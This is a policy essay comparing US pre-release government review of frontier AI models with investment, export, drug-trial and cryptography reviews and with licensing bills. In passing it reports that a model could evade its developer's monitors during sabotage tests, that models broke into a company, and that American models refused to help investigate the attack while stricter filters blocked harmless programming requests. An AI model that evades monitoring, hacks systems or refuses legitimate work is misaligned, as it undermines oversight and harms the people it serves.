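Government review has already changed the public release dates of some models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on the day it had planned to release it to everyone. Quartz (2026) reported in June that each AI developer was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed before big launches. A developer that expects a review has reason to involve officials early, so that government testing overlaps with its own.

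Other effects remain predictions. In an August letter, five Democratic senators told the administration that developers might delay releases or move resources away from frontier work, and that customers might avoid building American models into important systems (U.S. Senate, 2026). A developer could also split a large improvement into several small updates, none of which looked important enough for a review. But the leading developers don't seem to have slowed their work because of the review. OpenAI released Astra a month after the letter, and Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon.

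Developers can avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, because open-weight models are exempt. This would make little sense for OpenAI or Anthropic, because competitors could then sell the same model. It is more plausible for a company that trails the leaders and earns its money elsewhere, for example from chips or advertising. No developer has publicly said that it chose open weights to avoid the review.

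Customers might move to open models before developers do. The senators observed that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List roughly doubled after the June shutdown. That fits their argument that unpredictable rules drive customers to Chinese models, but a share price can rise for many reasons and is weak evidence of what customers bought. They also mentioned that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American ones refused to help. The safeguards caused that problem, not the review, but such refusals will become more common if developers make their safeguards stricter to satisfy officials. The new filter Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back already blocked more harmless programming requests.

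A developer can also postpone the review by keeping a model for its own researchers. This temptation will grow as models become more useful for AI research, since an unreleased model can help build the next one. If Nolan is right that the review limits access for the developer's own staff, companies have even more reason to submit late. Developers may still check models before using them internally. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model before employees used it, but OpenAI set that rule itself and could drop it.

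### Candour with testers

Reviewers learn more when developers tell them what is wrong with a model. The June shutdown gave developers a reason to say less, because it began with Amazon's report of a weakness in Fable 5. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. A cautious developer might now give outside testers less access, or make them sign agreements about whom they may tell. The testers might describe their findings more mildly.

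There is no public evidence that developers have become less frank about their models' weaknesses, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic promised in its settlement to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview for Astra that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. These disclosures were embarrassing to publish on launch day. However, officials have never withdrawn a model for evading monitors, so OpenAI risked less by admitting this than it would by reporting a new way to get hacking help from a model. If developers have become less frank about new ways to get hacking help, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

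## What similar reviews in other fields show

The AI review is only a few months old and most of its results are secret, but four older American reviews have run long enough to judge. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies, screens foreign investments for security risks. The Commerce Department reviews some encryption products before export, and the FDA reviews plans to test new drugs on people. In the early 1980s, the NSA began reviewing academic papers on cryptography before publication.

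Filing is mostly voluntary for investments and was entirely voluntary for papers. The other two reviews are compulsory, but the applicant may go ahead after 30 days if officials don't object.

| | Foreign investment | Encryption exports | Drug trials | Cryptography papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The companies file, or CFIUS calls the deal in | Published technical categories | Any plan to test a new drug on people | The author sends in a paper |
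| Time limit | 30 days for a short filing, up to 120 for a full one | 30 days | 30 days | No fixed limit |
| If time runs out | No automatic clearance | Export may go ahead, except to embargoed countries | The trial may begin | The author is free to publish throughout |
| Power behind it | The president can block or undo the deal | Export licensing | The FDA can delay or stop the trial | Arms-export rules, of doubtful legality |
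| Stopped or changed | Conditions on 12% of full filings in 2025 | Unclear | 8.9% held in 2013 | 2 of about 46 raised concerns by 1982 |
| Became mandatory? | For some deals, under a 2018 law | Always was, but became lighter | Always was | Not by 1996 |

### Foreign investment

Most companies file with CFIUS because they want the protection of a "safe harbour". Once the committee clears a deal, neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen it unless the companies gave false information or break the terms they agreed to. A buyer that doesn't file may save three months, but CFIUS can still review the deal, even after completion, and the president can order the buyer to sell the company.

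The companies can send a short "declaration", which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full "notice". A notice gets a 45-day review, then if necessary a 45-day investigation, which CFIUS can extend by 15 days in extraordinary cases. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The law also sets deadlines before the review begins. CFIUS normally has ten business days to comment on a draft notice and ten to accept a formal one, and in 2025 it averaged about five for comments and three for acceptance. Executive Order 14409 has no such deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so an AI review can stall before its 30 days begin.

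CFIUS received 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, according to its annual report, and investigated 114 of the notices. It imposed or negotiated conditions on 25, such as limits on who could see sensitive technology. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually because CFIUS had found a risk and they needed more time to consider its terms. Companies gave up seven deals because CFIUS saw no adequate remedy or because they rejected the one it proposed. The president blocked two. Over ten years, presidents decided nine of 2,263 notices, or about one in 250. The threat of a ban affects many more deals than bans do.

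Officials also appear to use all the time they have. The median declaration took 30 days, the median notice that closed in the first stage took 45, and the median notice that went to investigation took 91. If Trump had signed the 90-day draft of the AI order, many reviews would probably have taken close to 90 days.

When Congress let funding lapse in late 2025 and early 2026, the law paused even these deadlines for active cases, for more than 120 days in total. An AI developer could hardly delay a new model that long.

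CFIUS dates from 1975, but Congress did not make any filing mandatory until 2018. The filing requirement covers certain investments in critical technology, including some that give the buyer no control, and certain purchases by investors with substantial foreign-government ownership. In 2025, 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory.

For everything else, CFIUS has to look for unreported deals itself. It searches commercial databases, news reports, tips and classified intelligence. In 2025 this produced thousands of possible cases, of which it investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The search takes a lot of work and leads to few filings, but it makes the threat to call in a deal believable.

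A duty to file makes evasion easier to punish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this argument for a proposed register of high-risk AI research plans. Anyone who avoided registration would commit a flagrant violation and could not easily claim it was an accident. In 2025, CFIUS formally found twice that companies had broken the duty to file.

### Encryption exports

In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the same export list as weapons, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). At the time of the *Bernstein* case, officials faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president. Now, for the more sensitive products, the exporter sends a classification request to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and may export after 30 days even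 if the bureau hasn't answered. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request.

Exporters can tell whether they need to file because BIS publishes the categories, which include network infrastructure equipment, source code that is not public and products customised for governments. They classify most other products themselves and send BIS a report once a year. The categories depend mainly on what a product is, not on how much damage somebody could do with it, so an engineer can check them during design, which an AI developer can't do with a secret test of hacking ability.

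The wait also depends on the destination. Under BIS's *License Exception ENC*, exporters of one group of sensitive products can ship to a list of favoured countries as soon as they have filed, and to most others after 30 days. Embargoed countries are excluded. The AI framework could use a similar list to determine which allies' companies can be trusted partners, which officials had left open in August.

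The encryption review has become lighter over time. In 2010, BIS dropped the 30-day wait for most products and required only a registration and yearly reports. By then, ordinary consumer software used strong encryption, and there was little point in reviewing each new product that did. An AI threshold that moves with the best existing models would similarly exempt older capabilities, without a new rule each time.

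### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the FDA, and may start 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. Under a hold, according to FDA guidance, the trial may not begin until the agency gives permission, but the agency must reply within 30 days once the company has answered all its objections.

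In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them on hold within the 30-day review period. More than half of those 125 became active within a year. The most common reasons for holds concerned how the company made the drug, not trial design or toxicity in animals, and applicants could have avoided many of the holds by following the FDA's published guidelines. Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues at the FDA later studied holds from 2016 to 2021 to see which manufacturing problems had caused them. Later applicants can learn from such studies what to fix, but smaller AI developers have no similar help while CAISI's assessments of American models stay secret.

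The hold rate depends on the reviewers as well as the drugs. For biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, the rate fell from 26% in the 2021 fiscal year to 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Joneckis, an FDA official, attributed the drop to revised internal practices, better staff training and earlier contact with companies. Earlier contact may have improved the applications, but the other two changes were internal to the FDA.

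The comparison with AI has an important limit, because the FDA's 30-day wait applies only to starting a trial. A first trial usually involves a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, and the company still needs full approval before it can sell the drug. The closest equivalent in AI is the partner stage, when a limited group has access that the developer can withdraw. The FDA's example therefore supports giving partners a model when officials don't respond, but not general release on the same terms, since the AI order has no second check before public release.

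### Cryptography papers

The NSA's earlier attempt at voluntary review also began with a threat. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society, warning that presenting new cryptography at a conference could break arms-export law. The NSA disowned the letter. But the next year it had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin. The government lifted the order after protests. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, announced that the agency would seek a law to limit publication unless someone found a satisfactory alternative.

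A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the NSA was to return papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. Unlike the AI order, the proposal included an appeal process. An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could publish even after losing.

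By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. A panel of the ACM (1994), a professional society for computer scientists, found that the experiment, planned for two years, was still running after fourteen. Some authors had held back papers at the NSA's request and others had made minor changes, but the NSA made few requests and the panel saw no lasting chilling effect on research. The National Research Council agreed two years later, but it relied on the ACM's account, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

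Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure, citing a book that described it as "all but officially ignored". That seems too harsh, because the field published fewer than 100 papers a year and the scheme received a respectable 46 submissions in its first year or so. But perhaps half the papers went unreviewed, and the NSA mainly feared a single "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough. If so, such a paper had roughly an even chance of never reaching the NSA, and Pierce was right that the damage would be complete once somebody published it.

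The scheme had weak legal backing. When researchers did not cooperate, the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws, which Pierce took to mean the arms-export rules. But Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use those rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas.

The government had more control over some researchers because it funded them. In 1980 the National Science Foundation gave Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, a grant on condition that he let it review any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Some officials similarly wanted to make AI review a condition of federal contracts.

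Pierce also compared three earlier schemes of voluntary censorship. The press scheme of the First World War largely failed because newspapers outside it printed the information anyway. A 1954 scheme to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad did no better. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government's Office of Censorship issued a narrow code and identified which military information to withhold. Wartime patriotism may have helped, but it had not been enough in the First World War. This is modest evidence that people are more willing to cooperate when they know exactly what officials want.

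### Release by default

Applicants for encryption exports and drug trials may go ahead if officials don't answer in time. This rule determines who bears the cost when an agency is overloaded. Let *p* be the share of cases that officials ought to stop, *H* the harm from letting one of those through and *D* the cost of holding up a harmless one. For each case that officials fail to finish, release by default has an expected cost of *pH*, and a hold by default costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better default if:

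H / D < (1 − p) / p

If *p* is 8.9%, as in the FDA's figures for 2013, the right-hand side is about 10, so release by default makes sense if wrongly starting a trial is less than about ten times as bad as wrongly delaying one. If officials ought to stop one frontier model in 50, the right-hand side is 49. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $150 million, as in the earlier invented example. Release is then the better default only if a dangerous model would do less than about $7.4 billion of damage. A model that let criminals into thousands of company networks might well do more. The expected damage is much smaller if only vetted partners have the model, which is another reason to use this default only for the partner stage.

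The formula covers only cases that officials haven't finished. When FDA reviewers find a serious problem, they can impose a hold on day 29 and give their reasons. Officials who are worried about an AI model on day 29 have no equivalent under the order. They can ask the developer to wait, or turn to something as drastic as the export-control letter of June. A deadline is easier for officials to accept if they also have a limited power to pause it, but only Congress could make that power binding.

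All three reviews with fixed deadlines have had ways to extend them. Under an older version of the encryption rule, days when BIS had a request on "hold without action" did not count towards the 30-day limit. FDA reviewers can restart the clock when a company changes its application partway through. CFIUS can let companies withdraw and refile. Some flexibility is reasonable, since companies often need time to fix a problem, but a developer planning a launch should not treat a 30-day limit as a guarantee.

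### What made voluntary filing work

CFIUS has the best record of large-scale voluntary filing, mainly because it can offer a safe harbour in return. The AI order offers none, and letting the government test Fable 5 did not protect Anthropic in June. In the earlier example, a large developer would lose $760 million in a shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown is 30% when it refuses review and 15% when it takes part, review saves it an expected $114 million, less than the $150 million that the delay costs. A safe harbour that removed the remaining risk would raise the expected saving to $228 million, and the developer should then take part.

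An AI safe harbour would need wider exceptions than CFIUS allows, because officials would need to act if somebody found a serious way around a model's safeguards, which may happen the day after they clear it. But they could promise not to reopen a case on evidence they already had, and to give the developer a fixed time to repair a new weakness unless attackers were already using it.

CFIUS must by law keep filings secret, normally including the fact that a company has filed, yet each year it publishes how many filings it received, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The White House could publish the same information about its reviews of AI models without revealing any test questions.

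The cryptography scheme had no safe harbour, but it had other advantages. Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, the NSA understood the subject, and problem papers were rare. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, at least for hacking. It is less certain that problem cases will be rare, because each new generation of models may be a problem for the same reason as the last.

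### Where the comparison fails

CFIUS can undo a purchase and the FDA can stop a trial, but nobody can recall a published paper or released model weights. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but attackers can still use any software flaws they have already found with it. Encryption products can't be recalled either, but one more product seldom changes what foreign buyers can get. A model far ahead of its rivals does change what they can get, so a mistake in reviewing it has more serious consequences.

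AI reviewers also have weaker tests. FDA reviewers can draw on decades of experience with animal studies and manufacturing standards, and their hold rate for biological products still fell by two-thirds in about three years. Decisions at CFIUS vary too. According to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 23% of notices had conditions in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Decisions about AI models will probably vary at least as much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and so is what millions of users will do with a model.

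Finally, there are very few frontier developers. CFIUS and the FDA handle hundreds of cases a year, so applicants can learn from the statistics and notice if officials treat them unusually. Officials may see only a dozen frontier models in a year. If 10% of models deserved a hold, there would still be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none of the 12 did, so a year without trouble would be weak evidence that the models were safe. With so few cases, readers might also be able to tell from annual figures which company had a problem. But officials can easily keep track of a handful of developers, whereas CFIUS has to search through thousands of deals.

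### Whether voluntary review becomes mandatory

Davida, the professor with the secrecy order, was the only member of the cryptography study group to vote against its plan. He feared, among other things, that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review. David Sacks made a similar objection to the AI order in May 2026. Some researchers would welcome such a progression. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring developers first to notify the government of large training runs, then to submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually to get approval in advance.

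The older reviews developed in different ways. Review of cryptography papers was still voluntary in 1996, fifteen years after Davida's warning, and the encryption review became lighter. Of the four, only CFIUS moved from voluntary to mandatory filing, after 43 years and for kinds of deal that Congress could define in advance. Congress could make AI review mandatory much sooner if a developer outside the scheme released a model that did serious harm.

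## Comparison with licensing

Congress could make AI review mandatory by requiring developers to submit each model for testing. It could also forbid release until officials approved the model, and only that would be licensing. No American law does either for frontier models, though several bills would. China has required a review of public AI services since 2023.

### What a licensing system needs

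People who argue for or against licensing AI usually have drug approval in mind. Full approval to sell a drug requires a much stricter procedure than the 30-day wait before a trial.

| Part | Drug approval | AI review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans sales of unapproved new drugs | None cited |
| Duty to apply | Any company that wants to sell a new drug | None |
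| Standard of proof | The company must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works | None published |
| Deadline | 180 days in the statute; the FDA's own goal for most new drugs is ten months, or six for priority drugs, after a 60-day initial check | 30 days before partner access |
| Penalties | Seizure, court orders, fines and prison | None |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a federal appeals court | None |

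The burden of proof matters most, because it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. A drug company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe for its intended use and, since 1962, that it works, so the FDA can refuse approval without showing that the drug is dangerous. Under the AI order, officials who object to a model have to persuade the developer or find another power to stop it.

A similar standard would be hard to write for AI. No developer can prove that its model will never misbehave, since a model that passes 3,000 tests could still fail once in every thousand tasks. Drugs don't have to be harmless either, but the FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for patients with a particular disease. A frontier model has millions of uses, and nobody can add up their benefits during a review. An AI licence would therefore have to depend on narrower questions, such as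 whether the model lets attackers do much that existing models don't, and whether its safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack.

### The case for approval regulation

Some researchers call licensing of this kind "approval regulation". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a system in which developers would need permission at up to three points: before training a model, before publishing its weights and before offering access over the internet. At each point the developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing and an analysis of possible threats.

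Proposals to license AI draw on the practices of three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacturer to build copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research to monitoring after sale, so its reviewers are less likely to find unexpected problems at the end. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and it also requires features that prevent accidents. Similar safeguards for AI might include isolating a model from outside networks and stopping anyone from copying its weights.

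Governments usually regulate after a disaster, as when the United States created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher's main argument is that this may be too late for AI, because society may not recover from a disaster caused by a system more intelligent than people. This is a good argument for controls on training and internal use, where such a system would first be dangerous. It is less relevant to a model that only helps criminals find software flaws, because defenders can recover from that, though with some losses.

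Mark and Scher think a licensing statute could survive the constitutional limits on prior restraint. They worry more that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

### China's security assessment

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly any public chatbot. Companies that use a model only internally or for research are exempt.

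A technical standard from early 2024 sets out the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of sampled harmless ones. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year.

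Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that China did not originally plan to license AI models. It began in 2022 with a register of algorithms, and companies could register after a launch. Over time, registration became licensing as regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel fears that an American review could develop the same way, and that officials could eventually ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

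China's experience shows that a filing requirement can become an approval requirement while keeping the same name. It is weaker evidence that American officials would end up controlling political content, because China's 2023 rules openly required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and American courts would almost certainly strike down such a condition. The pace of Chinese filings is also a poor guide to the pace of American reviews, because checking answers to a standard set of questions is much quicker than finding out whether a model can break into a network.

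Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite compulsory review. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking. The review may have slowed them somewhat, but a shortage of advanced chips probably slowed them more.

### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three of the American proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Two other bills would give powers to other departments.

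| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval, based on independent evaluation | Yes, by refusing approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Government tests against government standards | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, for dangerous models | Original bill in committee; revision announced in November |
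| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | No test | Yes, by the Department of Homeland Security | In committee since July |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department tests | Only if the developer skips the tests | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he had argued in October that voluntary measures were not enough, citing the profit motive and a "collective action problem", in which a company that puts safety first falls behind its rivals. A rule that applied to every developer would ease that problem, since a developer loses less ground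 by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

The SAFE AI Act is in some ways stricter than the MONITOR Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before employees use them and before the public does. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which might amount to a ban on fully automated research. Representative Celeste Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer so far. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

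The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than models. Under the original version, independent organisations would check whether each large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praised this design because Congress would not have to put detailed technical standards into law. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* described the Act as a "visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power.

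Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced that version in July. Obernolte, a Republican, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since added audits of AI systems that help build their successors and dropped the plan to override stricter state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after release. Companies would have to be able to shut down their largest systems and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. The bill covers only systems that companies offer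 to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

The penalty may also be too low. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. In the earlier example, a shutdown cost a large developer $40 million a day, so the developer would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, unless a court intervened.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require testing but not licensing. A developer could not release an advanced model without taking part in the Energy Department's programme, but a bad result would not in itself block the release. OpenAI's June proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI was weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the developer could release its model if CAISI missed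 the deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as models. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. High-risk systems would need approval before release. She has not introduced the framework as a bill.

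None of this is likely to become law soon. Bills that don't pass by early January lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be difficult without weakening the bill until it was not very useful.

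### Amodei's plan

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it has five elements:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before they trained it or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block an unsafe model.
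- Evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access".
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

Amodei opposes a general pause. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary in Hot Air, reports that his plan would let officials block training and internal use as well as sales, but only through a defined administrative process. The plan would therefore cover models that are still in training or used only internally, which the review under the order mostly misses.

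It also goes further than Anthropic's draft bill of October, under which the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the department could do this only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. That is plausible, because in June officials took Fable 5 offline within hours without asking a judge.

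Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the part on state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was unconvinced. He liked much of Amodei's essay but noted that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Bullock proposed a fair test, which is that somebody should write the bill the essay describes and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

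Other critics think the plan is too weak even if Anthropic is sincere. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

### Regulatory capture

In August, David Sacks criticised a proposal for an industry-backed testing body as regulatory capture, attributing the proposal to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In remarks reproduced in a partisan article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to queue for tests while China caught up. Such a system, if expensive, could also keep smaller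 companies out of the market.

The usual reply is that licensing would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic's June framework, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covers a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The $5 million of fixed review costs in the earlier example would be at most 1% of revenue for a company that qualified through its earnings, which answers much of the objection about cost. But a start-up without revenue could still qualify through its research spending, and Congress could lower the thresholds later.

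Other critics fear that the companies would make the rules too weak. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) cites Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and provided for optional audits, while many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that under Amodei's plan companies might continue dangerous work with government approval. Hot Air objects that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

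These are reasons to be careful about who writes the standards and who pays the testers. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set the standards and would use government testers. A bill that relies on private evaluators could have the regulator assign them to developers and pay them from a common fee, so no evaluator depends on a developer for its next contract.

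Voluntary review is also subject to capture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a framework that their smaller rivals have never read. A licensing agency would at least have to publish its rules. But a captured agency could keep a competitor off the market, which the voluntary scheme has no formal power to do.

### When a review is worth the delay

A review is worth its delay if:

chance of serious danger × chance of detection × chance that the finding changes the release × harm avoided > cost of delay

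Suppose that 2% of frontier models have a serious danger that their developers have missed, that reviewers detect it half the time, and that a finding always changes the release. If a changed release avoids $20 billion of harm, the expected benefit is:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × $20 billion = $200 million

A 30-day review then breaks even when delay costs about $6.7 million a day. If a bad finding changes the release only half the time, the benefit falls to $100 million and the break-even to $3.3 million a day. These numbers are invented, and the result is proportional to each of them. If only one model in 500 has such a danger, the break-even is a tenth as large.

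In the earlier example, a large developer lost $5 million a day, or $150 million in 30 days. At that cost, the review is worthwhile if developers must act on its findings, but not if they ignore half of them.

Licensing mainly changes the third factor, because a developer can't legally release a model after being refused a license. It also covers developers that would not have volunteered for review. Including them matters out of proportion to their number if developers with something to hide are the most likely to stay out. If two of ten developers stay out but have half of the dangerous models, voluntary review loses half of its possible benefit.

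A licence does not in itself improve the tests, and the cost of a longer review soon exceeds its benefit. With a benefit of $200 million and a cost of $5 million a day, even a binding review stops being worthwhile after 40 days. If 90 days of testing raised the chance of detection to 80%, the benefit would be $320 million, but the delay would cost $450 million. A 300-day review, roughly the FDA's ten-month goal, would cost $1.5 billion. With the original chance of detection, the harm avoided would have to be $150 billion to justify that cost.

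The formula leaves out false alarms, which also cost more when findings are binding. If reviewers wrongly hold 5% of harmless models for another 60 days, the average cost per model rises by about $15 million. The formula also leaves out the repairs trusted partners make during the wait. If those repairs prevented another $60 million of damage, the 30-day voluntary review would be worthwhile after all, with a benefit of $160 million against a cost of $150 million. A licensing law could include a partner stage too, but drug approval is a poor example to follow, because most patients can't use a drug while the FDA considers it.

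### Coverage, predictability and abuse

Licensing could cover developers that don't care about the administration's goodwill. The government could make American companies stop hosting an unlicensed Chinese model, but it could not prevent a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. Revenue thresholds can also leave out new models. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, applies only if a system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Unless the law counts a new model as part of an older system, the model would be exempt in its first months, when defenders are least prepared for it.

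Developers could plan better under licensing, since they would know from the law whether to apply and what to prove. But they would still be unsure if the law's terms were poorly defined. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Officials could abuse either system. The Center for American Progress describes a president who blocks one company's model but lets a rival that his family has invested in release its own. Under the present scheme, he could do this with a phone call. A licensing law would require officials to give reasons that a court could review, but it would also give later administrations a permanent power to refuse licenses. The Center therefore wants any power to restrict models to be temporary and subject to mandatory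 disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

If Congress created a licence but left other backstop powers such as export controls as they are, a licensed developer could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The October draft dealt with this by barring other agencies from suspending a model. A licensing law needs some rule of this kind if the licence is to protect its holder, though critics had good reason to dislike the draft's high threshold for harm.

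### Where voluntary review does better

Voluntary review can start much sooner than licensing. Officials completed the framework about two months after Trump signed the order. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most requirements would not apply until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but routine tests would begin several generations of models later.

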